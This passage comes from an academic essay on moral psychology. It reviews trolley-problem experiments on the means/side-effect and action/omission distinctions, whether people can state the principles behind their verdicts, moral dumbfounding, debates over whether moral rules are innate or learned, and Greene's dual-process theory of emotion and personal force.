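Laziness or clumsy writing is unlikely to explain the poor explanations of the intention pairs, because participants explained the action pairs well under the same conditions. A smaller difference in ratings is also an unlikely cause. The average standardised difference was about the same for intention (0.28) as for contact (0.32), yet participants gave sufficient explanations almost twice as often for contact. The result is therefore good evidence that most people whose ratings fit the intention principle could not state it when asked, although a third of the explanations were sufficient.

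The 81% for the action principle shows that most people can state it, but not that they used it. Cushman and Greene, in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, describe a brain-imaging study that suggests they did not. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with deliberately applying rules, was more active when people judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful actions. Activity was highest in the people who condemned omissions most. If people were applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been highest in those who excused them most. Condemning an omission seems to take more effort than excusing one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same region is active in many kinds of effortful thinking.

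Participants often noticed that physical contact had affected their judgments, then rejected it as a justification. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, but "that view is hard to justify now". It would be odd for people to reason consciously from a principle and reject it in the same session. Cushman and colleagues think these participants probably judged intuitively and worked out the principle when they had to explain their judgments.

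This is a problem for the method, because if people can find a principle by comparing two texts, the share of sufficient explanations partly measures how easy each difference is to spot. A push is easy to notice, but seeing whether a plan needs the man's body takes some thought. The researchers suggest that this may be why people did worse on intention. Still, participants who miss a difference with both texts in front of them are unlikely to have noticed it earlier, when they were judging the cases one at a time.

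### The man on the loop

The 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues had about 5,000 participants from 120 countries, though most were American. Several differences between the stories could explain the 89% for Denise and the 11% for Frank, so the researchers wrote two more cases that differ in little except whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

Ned is walking near the tracks when he sees a runaway train heading for five men. He can throw a switch that turns it temporarily onto a side track, where hitting a heavy man would slow it and give the five time to escape. Oscar is in the same position, except that a heavy object would slow the train, and a man is standing in front of the object. Both Ned and Oscar would redirect a runaway train without touching anybody. On Mikhail's act trees, Ned's collision with the man would be on the trunk and Oscar's on a side branch.

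Of those who saw Ned's case first, 56% judged his act permissible, compared with 72% for Oscar. This 16-point gap is about a fifth of the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank. If the effects of the differences between the cases add up, most of the larger gap comes from something other than the means/side-effect distinction.

The 56% who judged Ned's act permissible are also a problem for Mikhail's two rules, which forbid the act because Ned needs the train to hit the man. Thomson reached the same verdict in 1985, when she introduced a looped track as a counterexample to the idea that using someone makes the moral difference.

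Only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in a single session judged them differently, probably because the texts are so alike. To find more people to question, the researchers wrote to participants who had judged only one of the cases, on average 20 weeks earlier, and asked about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. The researchers discounted 45 of their explanations, which were blank or added assumptions to the story. Three of the remaining 23 were sufficient. With so few answers, the true share of sufficient explanations could be anywhere between 2% and 34%.

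### How large is the effect?

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, pooled 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. In some of these studies, the agent pushes or bumps the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case. Feltz and May separated these from the studies without this personal contact. Studies with the contact vary both it and the means/side-effect distinction, so the studies without it are the fairer measure of the distinction.

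When different people rated each case on a scale, they rated harm as a means 0.99 standard deviations worse than harm as a side effect if the act involved personal contact, and 0.41 worse if it didn't. When the same people rated both cases, the differences were 0.71 and 0.24. In studies with yes-or-no answers and no personal contact, the odds that someone would permit the act were about 2.2 times as high if the harm was a side effect. All the effects without contact were statistically significant, though the 0.41 difference was only narrowly so.

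Individual experiments on looped-track trolley cases have given inconsistent results. Mikhail found that 48% of participants permitted harm as a means and 62% permitted it as a side effect. Zimmerman found 89% for both in 2013, and May found 77% for both in unpublished work. Feltz and May think that the studies that found no effect were probably too small to detect one.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a series of published psychology experiments with thousands of new participants, and its results support these findings in a much larger sample. Of the new participants, 53% judged Ned's act permissible and 64% judged Oscar's permissible. For Denise and Frank, the figures were 71% and 17%. Both gaps were smaller than in 2007 but still clear, whereas several other findings the project tested did not replicate, such as the claim that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully.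 The gap between Denise and Frank was somewhat smaller among participants who had seen trolley problems before, but the gap between Ned and Oscar was almost the same.

Other replications found similar results. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two preregistered studies, in Hong Kong and the United States, in which people judged harm as a by-product more leniently than direct harm, by a little under half a standard deviation. In *To beckon or not to beckon*, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) built on cases by the philosopher Peter Railton in which the agent only gestures. In one case, the agent waves five workers off the track, but another man sees the wave and steps into the trolley's path. In the other, the agent beckons to a large man so that his body will stop the trolley. Railton had found that people accept the wave and reject the beckoning. McHugh and colleagues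 identified a confound in Railton's study, ran a stricter version, and found that judgments depend both on personal force and on whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Personal force also affected judgments in every cultural cluster of the 45-country study that Bago and his colleagues ran through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories.

The means/side-effect distinction therefore has a real but modest effect on its own. Feltz and May point out that if half of people drew the distinction strongly and the other half ignored it, the average would look much like the one they found. They also suggest that a push may help people notice that the agent is using the victim, without itself being a reason for their judgment. If the first suggestion is right, many people have no such principle to state when they explain their judgments; if the second is right, they have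 one but often fail to notice that it applies.

### The findings against Hauser

Hauser was an author of both the 2006 and 2007 studies. In 2010 Harvard found him responsible for eight instances of research misconduct, and he resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated data in a 2002 paper on whether tamarin monkeys can learn patterns of syllables, falsified the coding of monkeys' behaviour in unpublished experiments, and misreported methods or results in work on rhesus monkeys. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct.

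The federal findings all concern experiments with monkeys, not the web studies of moral judgment. This does not clear the web studies, because the Office deals only with research supported by the US Public Health Service, and Hauser and colleagues name a Guggenheim award as the funding for the 2007 project. The replication by Klein and colleagues is more reassuring, since it found the same pattern of verdicts in both pairs of cases with new participants. But it tested only the verdicts, so the evidence about people's explanations still depends more heavily on the original studies. In those, Hauser's co-authors Fiery Cushman and Liane Young coded the explanations, with a colleague's help in 2006.

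### From "cannot explain" to "unconscious"

The argument from these studies to an unconscious rule has roughly this form.

1. A person's verdicts fit a principle.
2. When asked to explain the verdicts, she does not state the principle.
3. If she had consciously reasoned from it, she would be able to state it.
4. So she did not consciously reason from it.
5. So she applied it unconsciously.

It is doubtful that the 68 people who permitted Oscar's act but forbade Ned's were following a principle. They judged the two cases months apart, and on such a divisive question some of them may simply have changed their minds. If everyone's second answer had been unrelated to the first and had followed the proportions in the main sample, at least 44% of those who replied would have given this pair of answers, more than the 33% who did. People who merely changed their minds had no principle to report,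 so their failure to report one is not evidence that they followed one unconsciously. The researchers could have checked for this by asking another group about the same case twice. The problem is less serious for the 2006 study, because its participants rated both cases in one session.

The third step assumes that people remember what they were thinking. Someone might have consciously noticed that Ned was using the man and then forgotten it. This is quite possible after 20 weeks, but much less plausible for the 2006 study, in which participants explained themselves in the same session, with the stories in front of them. Forgetting should also have affected the action principle, which most people stated without trouble. But people may forget a thought that lasts only a moment, so asking them to think aloud while they read would be a better test than asking them afterwards.

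People might also know a principle without being able to put it into words. Hauser and colleagues argued that even if participants could recognise the right principle in a list, this would not necessarily be evidence of conscious reasoning, because they might pick whichever principle happened to fit their verdicts. That is true, but the test is one-sided if failing to state a principle shows that it is unconscious, while recognising it does not show that it is conscious. A fairer test would check whether people who pick a principle go on to apply it to new cases.

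Even if the first four steps hold, the fifth does not follow. The imaginary judges who go by resemblance or add up points do not apply the principle, even unconsciously, but their verdicts can still fit it. What people say about their reasons is evidence against one account of how they judged, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

### Moral dumbfounding

The second step raises a different problem because experimenters decide what counts as stating a reason. Their criteria have been the main point of dispute about moral dumbfounding, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's term for when people insist on a verdict they cannot justify.

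Haidt and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people said it was wrong. According to Cushman and Greene, such people argue that a child might have genetic defects, that the family would be embarrassed, or that the siblings would regret it, but they still condemn the act when none of these reasons applies. In the end they say they just know it is wrong. Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually begin as intuitions, and that people reason mainly to justify them afterwards.

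Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that people in such studies had reasons, which the experimenters had discounted. Many did not believe the assurances that nothing bad would come of the incest. A person who thinks incest is likely to damage a family has a reason to condemn it, and an interviewer cannot remove that reason by saying that this family was fine. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is also a reason, even if the interviewer wanted a further one. When Royzman and his colleagues set aside everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, very few dumbfounded people were left.

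Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that endorsing a reason does not show that a person judged by it. They also checked whether people mentioned the reason without prompting and applied it consistently elsewhere. Few people did all of this for harm-based reasons, so dumbfounding reappeared under the stricter standard. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Haidt's interviews probably exaggerated how many people lacked reasons, but Royzman's test was too generous, since people can agree with a reason that never occurred to them.

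Royzman's objection also applies to the trolley studies. Of 597 people who permitted Denise's act and forbade Frank's, Hauser and colleagues discounted 267, either because they left the explanation blank or because they added an assumption, for example that a man's body could not stop a train. But someone who forbade the push because she thought it would not work knew why she forbade it. The reported 30% who gave sufficient explanations is a share of the remaining 330 people. As a share of all 597, the figure would be 17% if none of the discounted people had a genuine reason and 61% if all of them did. The higher figure is certainly too high, since it includes the blanks, but the result still depends heavily on how the explanations are coded.

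Some of the added assumptions seem to be inventions. In the 2006 study, participants said they had made a mistake or added facts to the story almost three times as often when explaining intention pairs as when explaining action pairs, even though some of the same stories appeared in both. If they had really misread or doubted a story, they should have given these explanations equally often whichever story the researchers paired it with. People seem to have made up these explanations when they could not find a better one.

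Cushman and colleagues make another objection to Haidt's method. Someone who condemns the siblings may be following the rule that siblings should not have sex, which she can state but cannot justify. Asking people why killing is worse than letting die could dumbfound them in the same way, although most of them readily cite that distinction. To show that someone cannot state the principle she judges by, an experimenter must first identify it, and matched pairs of cases are better for this than a single shocking story.

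### Reasons that come after the verdict

Experimenters sometimes know what caused a judgment because they planted the cause themselves. In an experiment published in 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word. Participants judged wrongdoers more harshly if the story contained that word. Some even condemned a student who had done nothing wrong, and justified this with vague suspicions about his motives. This shows that people can invent a reason for a verdict and sincerely believe it, though not how often they do so outside such experiments.

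This happens to experts too. Cushman and Greene report a study in which about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy judged cases like Frank's and cases like Denise's, in one order or the other, and later said whether they endorsed the principle of double effect. They were about 30% more likely to endorse it if they had seen the Denise-type case first, and the effect was just as strong among those with doctorates who specialised in ethics. They could all have stated the principle, but whether they accepted it depended partly on the verdicts they had just given, which depended on the order of the cases.

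Unconscious judgment can still be reasonable. May argues in *Reasoning beyond Consequences* that moral judgment involves both unconscious inference and conscious reasoning, and that neither is mere rationalisation after the fact. On his view, people infer at least an act's outcome and the agent's part in bringing it about. This view keeps the least controversial part of the comparison with grammar without requiring a list of hidden moral rules.

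The part people cannot state may not be a moral rule. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the means/side-effect distinction also affects how people understand acts that raise no moral question, and that it influences moral judgment by changing how intentional the harm seems. If so, people may be applying a rule that almost anyone can state, that it is worse to harm someone intentionally. They cannot explain why Ned's harm seems more intentional to them than Oscar's, because that impression would form unconsciously, much as the perception of depth does.

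This account also has a difficulty. Saying that Ned meant to hit the man and Oscar did not would presumably have counted as a sufficient explanation, yet very few participants gave one. Experimenters could ask people how intentional each harm was before asking them to explain their verdicts. If people rated Ned's harm as more intentional but still could not explain why they judged him more severely, they would be aware of the difference but unaware that it had influenced their verdicts.

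## Are the rules innate or learned?

If people judge by rules they cannot state, their parents probably did not teach them those rules explicitly. Mikhail and other defenders of moral grammar infer that part of the knowledge is innate, meaning that the mind has a structure, prior to experience, that leads children to the same basic rules under almost any normal upbringing. Philosophers call this view moral nativism. Empiricists reply that children can learn the rules with the general abilities they use to learn other things.

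### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Nativists rely on the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which Chomsky first made about language. English-speaking children turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" From simpler sentences, they could have guessed that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, which would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Chomsky claimed that children do not make this mistake, although they may never hear a sentence that would correct it. The child's experience, or "stimulus", is "poor" because it contains too little information to account for what the child ends up knowing.

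The moral version goes roughly like this.

1. Young children draw subtle distinctions between acts, for example by what the agent intended.
2. The distinctions depend on abstract features. Nobody can point to a side effect as one points to a dog.
3. Adults do not teach children these distinctions.
4. What children see and hear would fit many different rules, yet they arrive at roughly the same ones.
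5. No general method of learning would reliably take them from that experience to those rules.
6. So part of the knowledge is innate.

Mikhail (2007) cites studies in which three- and four-year-olds used a person's purpose to tell apart two acts with the same result. Children of that age also treated theft and battery as different in kind from wearing pyjamas to school. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), he argues that critics underestimate what children have to learn. Parents could teach a list of commands such as "share your toys", but he thinks that even young children know something closer to a legal code, with its own theories of crime, contract and agency. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children. The parents seldom gave explicit instruction about moral rules, and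 when they did, they mostly said things like "no!" and "don't!"

This evidence makes it fairly clear that parents do not explicitly teach small children the difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect, but much less clear that small children know the difference. Telling a deliberate push from an accident requires an understanding of purposes, which infants begin to acquire in their first year. When Sandra Pellizzoni and colleagues gave simplified trolley stories to preschool children in 2010, they concentrated on whether the rescuer had to touch the victim, which is easy to see. Four-year-olds who can follow such a story have also already spent years watching adults approve and disapprove.

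The nativist argument depends most on the claim that no general learning method would be good enough to acquire the rules. This claim is also the hardest to establish, because it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts that children acquire surprisingly subtle rules from thin evidence, and argues in *Rational rules* (2021) that they do so by general-purpose statistical learning.

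In *Learning Moral Rules*, Lopez (2018) explains the idea with an experiment on how three- and four-year-olds learn words. Children who hear a new word applied to one Dalmatian extend it to dogs in general, but those who hear it applied to three Dalmatians extend it only to Dalmatians. "Dog" still fits all three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

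The size principle generalises this. If two hypotheses fit the examples and one covers only some of the other's cases, the examples favour the narrower hypothesis, and more strongly with each new example.

Suppose a teacher enforces one of two rules. The narrow rule forbids children to put toys on the floor, and the wide rule also forbids them to leave toys that are already there. There are ten ways to break the narrow rule and twenty ways to break the wide one, including the same ten. A child sees the teacher scold three classmates, all for putting toys on the floor. If every violation is equally likely to come up, each of these examples had a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the wide one. For all three, the chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 8,000. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, although nobody has told the child that leaving toys on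 the floor is allowed.

Partington and colleagues write this as p(D|h) = [1/size(h)]ⁿ, where D is the set of examples, h is the hypothesis, size(h) is the number of cases h covers and n is the number of examples. Bayes' rule then combines this probability with how likely the learner thought each rule was beforehand. A child who started with no preference should now be 8/9, or about 89%, confident of the narrow rule. If the child had instead thought the wide rule four times as likely, they should now favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1.

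Nichols extends this reasoning to double effect. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of making a classmate cry, either to create a diversion or as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. If adults scold children only for intended harms, as in the diversion case, a learner should infer a rule against intended harm rather than a broader rule against all foreseen harm.

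The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of violations. If the teacher has her back to the class and notices only toys that land with a crash, she will scold only the children who throw toys down, whichever rule she has in mind, so three such scoldings favour neither rule. Real parents may well notice what children do more readily than what children fail to do. If so, the evidence for the narrow rule is weaker than 8 to 1, and a child who ignores this will be too confident of that rule.

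### Teaching people new rules

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed this account in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) and tested it by teaching people rules through examples. *Learning social rules* (2016) summarises the experiments. Some participants saw only examples in which somebody broke a rule by causing a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. Participants applied a rule to omissions only if their examples had included some.

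*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example was enough to produce this result. The size principle alone can hardly explain this, since a single scolding in the classroom would favour the narrow rule by just 2 to 1. People seem to expect in advance that a rule will forbid people from producing an outcome but not from allowing it.

A nativist can say that this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it as an "overhypothesis", a generalisation about what generalisations are like. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each can draw one marble from the next bag and guess the colour of the rest. Likewise, someone who has learned dozens of rules about actions will expect the next rule to be about actions too. In three studies, the expectation shifted with the rules participants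 had learned beforehand. This shows that the expectation is flexible, but an innate expectation could be flexible too.

Mikhail's principle of natural liberty, which permits whatever is not forbidden, may also be learnable. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that people who had learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while people who had learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who had learned one rule of each type still tended to infer that other actions were allowed. The tendency was weaker when an action might do harm.

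Adults in such experiments have already lived with rules for decades, so children's answers are more informative about how people first acquire them. Partington and colleagues tested 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Participants saw an island where two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together and some members of each wore ribbons. They then saw four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and learned that each was breaking a rule. The researchers asked whether the rule also applied to ribbon-wearers in the other group.

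The size principle implies that the answer should depend on how large the groups are. If a rule applies to everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for all four offenders to be Glerks when a fifth of the islanders are Glerks, but much less surprising when four fifths are. The table shows how often people applied the rule to the other group, and how often an ideal learner with no initial preference would.

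| Offenders' group as a share of the island | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 0.1% | 6% | 29% |
| Adults | 28% | 39% | 48% |
| Children aged 5 to 8 | 52% | – | 55% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but they applied the rule to the other group far more often than the ideal learner would. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way from an initial bias towards rules that include everybody. This is only partly convincing. If the percentages reflect how probable people found the wider rule, the adults who saw a small group of offenders must have initially favoured it by about 240 to 1, and those who saw a large group by only about 2 to 1, so no single bias fits both results. People respond to group size, but much less than the formula implies.

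The children's results are a problem for Nichols. Seven- and eight-year-olds confined the rule to the offenders' group in 33% of usable trials when that group was small and 18% when it was large, as the size principle predicts. For five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 8% and 15%. The younger children did better when they had to say what the rule was, and other experiments have found that three- and four-year-olds can use similar statistics to work out what someone likes. Still, if children learn subtle moral rules this way by the age of four, their judgments should show more of this kind of learning at six. But the experiment tested only whom children think a rule applies to, and they might learn earlier whether a rule covers omissions or side effects.

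The learning account also assumes that a child comparing a rule about putting toys on the floor with one about leaving them there already has the concepts of doing and allowing, and regards these as the rules worth considering. The size principle helps a learner choose between hypotheses but does not supply them.

A rule against intended harm is also much simpler than the principle of double effect. On its own, it would let Denise turn the train onto a man to save her hat, since she would foresee his death but not intend it. To judge this wrong, a learner needs a wider rule against causing death, with an exception for when the good outweighs the bad and there is no better option. Experiments with ribbons do not show that people can learn such an exception from examples. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays,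 so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones.

Nichols has therefore weakened the claim that children could not acquire double effect through general learning, but he has not shown that they acquire it this way.

### Distinctions that come from understanding action

*Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* (Cushman and Young, 2011) traces the moral distinctions between doing and allowing, and between means and side effects, to how people understand causes and intentions in general. If children already understand doing, allowing and intending, they may need only a simple rule against intentional harm, with no innate or taught rule about means and side effects.

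To test this, they took the 18 pairs of stories from the 2006 study and wrote versions with nothing morally important at stake. In one of the original pairs, Ed is rushing five dying people to hospital with a cord hanging out of his car. He keeps driving, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. Jack, also rushing five people to hospital, passes a climber who is about to fall but could grab the cord if Jack slowed down. Jack keeps driving, and the climber falls. In the new versions of these two stories, the climber is a rock and the driver is late for the theatre.

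Twenty people rated the original stories and twenty rated the new ones. On a scale from 1 (the agent very much caused the outcome) to 7 (he did not cause it at all), the new stories averaged 1.80 for actions and 3.79 for omissions. On a similar scale for intention, outcomes that served as a means averaged 2.88 and side effects 4.03. People therefore see actions as more causal than omissions, and means as more intended than side effects, even when only a rock is falling. Physical contact did not affect either rating in the new stories.

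The rock matters because disapproval can change what people say about intentions and causes, as Knobe and Alicke found. In the original stories, all three distinctions affected both ratings, so some of those effects probably came from the moral judgment itself.

In a second experiment, 500 website visitors judged a story about a burglar who escapes by knocking over a barrel. Either the barrel hits a bystander, so that the policeman has to stop and help (harm as a means), or it makes the policeman dive out of the way and also happens to hit a bystander (harm as a side effect). If people judge harm as a means more harshly because it seems more intended, the difference should remain when the burglar tries to do harm and fails, and disappear when he does harm by accident. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher meant more wrong, failed attempts scored 5.34 for means and 4.67 for side effects. Accidents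 scored 2.37 and 2.76, a slight reversal. For actions and omissions, the pattern was the opposite, as expected if that distinction depends on causation, but the differences were small. When the burglar both intended and caused the harm, actions were rated only 0.17 points worse than omissions.

This account explains how children could draw distinctions that nobody taught them, without an innate moral rule for each one. It does not explain where the general understanding of action or the rule against intentional harm comes from, or why contact matters morally.

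Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported in 2010 that people in a rural Mayan community in Mexico judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, but did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, even though they saw actions as playing a greater causal role. A more educated and less rural Mayan group did judge actions worse. If this is right, people can see the causal difference between actions and omissions without treating it as morally important, and they may have to learn that it is. Given Hauser's record, the finding needs independent replication.

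### The same order in 42 countries

If societies everywhere draw the same distinctions, that might seem to favour an innate rule. Awad and colleagues also asked their volunteers about a looped track, where the man's body stops the train but nobody pushes him, as in Ned's case. On average, 81% endorsed the sacrifice for the switch, 72% for the loop and 51% for the footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. Support fell more between the loop and the footbridge, where someone has to push the man, than between the switch and the loop.

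Bago and colleagues found that personal force matters in every cultural group among their 27,502 participants. They also checked an earlier American finding that force matters more when the harm is intended. They confirmed it in the Western group of countries, but in the Eastern and Southern groups the result depended on which participants they excluded. Personal force is therefore the best candidate for a universal influence, and neither Mikhail's two rules nor Cushman and Young's account explains it.

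Awad and colleagues argue that basic cognitive processes explain the shared order better than cultural norms do. The shared order is evidence against the idea that each culture invents its distinctions arbitrarily, but it is compatible with an innate grammar, a shared understanding of action and a shared aversion to pushing people. It is also compatible with learning, since parents everywhere probably scold children more for pushing than for failing to help. People who answer online questionnaires may also have more in common with one another than with their neighbours. Small communities with little schooling, like the Mayan one, provide a harder test.

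*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* proposes that people everywhere value lives in much the same way but differ in how reluctant they are to intervene. This would explain the differences in how many people accept each sacrifice. American students had rated how much they valued various people and things relative to a chimpanzee, which was set at 1,000 points. The researchers used these ratings to predict which of two people British and Chinese students would save, and how quickly they would decide. In their model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for acting or for doing nothing. Someone who starts closer to the threshold for doing nothing needs more evidence to act.

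In one British experiment, the model fit best when its starting point was shifted 10% of the way towards doing nothing, and in another it needed no shift. For the Chinese students, the shift was 57%, and including it raised the share of variation in their responses that the model explained from 32% to 93%. This is good evidence that a general reluctance to intervene can produce large national differences without any difference in values. It is less useful for explaining why the footbridge comes last everywhere. In the first British experiment, for example, the dilemma only said that saving one person would cause another to be killed, so the scenarios differed only in who the two people were.

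### What children learn from other people

If Nichols is even partly right, other people's judgments help to form a person's moral rules in childhood, long before she faces pressure from a unanimous group. May points out that in Nichols's theory the child's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. Partington and colleagues mention an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. A child who saw adults condemn only theft within the group could infer such a rule by sound statistical reasoning.

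Nichols argues that learners also treat agreement as evidence. May illustrates this with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month, and works out that the season depends on where one lives. Likewise, a child who finds that people disagree about marrying cousins may decide that it is wrong only by some standards, while widespread agreement that stealing is wrong suggests that the rule applies to everyone. This is informational influence, but it changes the rule a person applies to later cases as well as her verdict on the current one.

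People can still revise what they have learned. *Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from understanding its purpose, and that people who ask about the purpose may find that the rule serves it badly. For example, it is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that would apply to men and not to women. May thinks many Americans changed their minds about homosexuality because they noticed they could not justify rejecting other gay people while loving and respecting a gay child or friend.

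Experiments on moral conformity can show how a group influenced people's judgments during the experiment. But participants who judged alone may also have learned their rules from others, so their answers cannot show what moral judgment would be like without social influence.

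## Other accounts of what the mind computes

People could compute moral verdicts without anything like Mikhail's rules. Some psychologists attribute the different verdicts about Denise and Frank to an emotional alarm. Others attribute them to a history of punishment, reasoning about the agent's plan, or ideas about what everyone affected would accept. Each account explains some verdicts better than moral grammar does and has trouble explaining others. The accounts also differ on how another person's opinion could affect the computation, which matters for explaining conformity.

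### Emotion against arithmetic

According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, an automatic emotional response to certain kinds of harm competes with a slower, deliberate weighing of outcomes to determine a moral judgment. Reading about Denise stirs little emotion, so most people compare five deaths with one and approve. Reading about Frank shoving a man to his death is far more upsetting, and for most people the emotion outweighs the comparison.

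Greene and four colleagues tested this by scanning people's brains. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene 2001) describes two experiments. In each, nine participants judged whether the acts proposed in 60 dilemmas were appropriate. Some dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. Two coders sorted the moral ones into "personal" dilemmas, which resembled the footbridge case, and "impersonal" ones, which were more like the switch case. In typical personal dilemmas, someone throws people off a sinking lifeboat or takes one person's organs to give to five others. Typical impersonal ones concern keeping the money from a lost wallet or voting for a policy that will probably cause more deaths than the alternatives.

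Three brain areas (the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus) were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others. Earlier studies had linked all three with emotion. Areas linked with working memory were less active, though one of these differences did not reappear in the second experiment.

The second experiment also measured how long people took to answer. People take longer to name the colour of green ink when it spells "red", because they read the word automatically and have to overcome that response. If they likewise have to overcome an emotion to approve of a push, they should take longer to approve than to disapprove. They did take longer to approve in the personal dilemmas, but there was no significant difference in the other two groups of dilemmas.

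Neither result is as strong as it looks. The three brain areas are also active when people remember events or think about other people's minds, so activity there does not show that people were feeling an emotion. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone accepted the proposed action. People reject outrageous suggestions quickly, which requires no conflict between two processes. Greene replied in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009) that McGuire and his colleagues had ignored or dismissed newer evidence, including behavioural experiments and three studies of patients.

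The patient studies are more persuasive than the original scans because they show a change in the brain coming before a change in judgment, whereas a scan shows only that the two occur together. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps connect emotion with decisions, accept footbridge-type sacrifices more often than other people do. The theory also requires evidence of the second process, and *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, 2004) provides some. Regions that researchers associate with abstract reasoning and self-control were active when people resolved difficult personal dilemmas, in which they could save more lives only by committing a personal violation.

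Mikhail objects that nearly all the personal dilemmas involved battery or homicide, while the impersonal ones included milder wrongs such as keeping somebody's money. The scans may therefore show little except that violence upsets people more than dishonesty does. His objection also raises again the point that people must classify an act before they can respond to it emotionally, since recognising battery and homicide is a step in his model.

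Greene's answer to McGuire also applies here. He holds that the dual-process theory and the personal/impersonal distinction are independent, so the theory can survive even if the distinction is a bad one. He had already called the distinction a "first cut" in 2001. His answer is fair, but it leaves the theory without an account of what triggers the emotion, and the scans don't rule out that the trigger is something in Mikhail's act tree.

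### Hands, poles and trapdoors

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested which features of the footbridge case make people judge the act harshly. Each participant judged one of four versions, in which Joe pushes the man off with his hands, pushes him off with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor with a switch while standing next to him, or uses the switch from a distance. People judged using the pole about as harshly as using hands, and the distant switch about as harshly as the near one. But they judged using the pole more harshly than using the near switch, by 0.4 standard deviations.

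The researchers concluded that "personal force" matters, meaning that the agent's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim, and that touch and closeness do not. A second set of cases gave the same result. In these, someone has to lighten a speedboat to save five drowning swimmers by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), pushing him out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing him out with an oar 2.33, while accelerating so that he tumbled off the back scored 3.3. The contact principle from the 2006 study therefore seems to be slightly wrong, and participants who named contact as the difference may have named something that only accompanied the cause.

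The team then varied force and intention together. Two of the four cases were like Ned's and Oscar's, with a looped track and no pushing. In the third, Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off as he passes. In the fourth, he has to push the man out of the way to reach the switch. People judged the deliberate push significantly less acceptable than each of the other three cases, which did not differ significantly from one another. Personal force made a difference only when Joe used it on purpose. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation that other factors did not explain.

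To see whether this held more widely, the researchers averaged the ratings for 19 stories from the 2006 study, again on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

Force lowered the rating of harm as a means by 0.66 points and did not lower the rating of harm as a side effect. But even without force, people rated harm as a means 0.67 points lower than harm as a side effect, which agrees with the modest effect that Feltz and May found across many studies.

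The pattern is hard for moral grammar to explain. Mikhail's two rules forbid both Ned's act and the deliberate push, because each uses a battery as a means, yet people judged the push more harshly. The pattern is equally hard to explain with a simple emotional theory, since an alarm that responded to muscular force would also go off when Joe knocks the man down in passing. If there is an alarm, it responds to force that the agent uses to carry out a plan, so the mind must already have worked out something about the plan. The interaction may also be a local habit of judgment, since Bago and colleagues could not clearly confirm it outside Western countries.

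### Acts that feel wrong because people punished them

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett separately proposed that the emotional process could be a kind of learning that researchers knew from work on animals and machines. A decision-maker can work out what an act will lead to, or can go by how acts like it have turned out before. The second method is much cheaper. It stores a single value for each type of act and updates the value after each experience:

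new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the surprise, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much each surprise changes the value.

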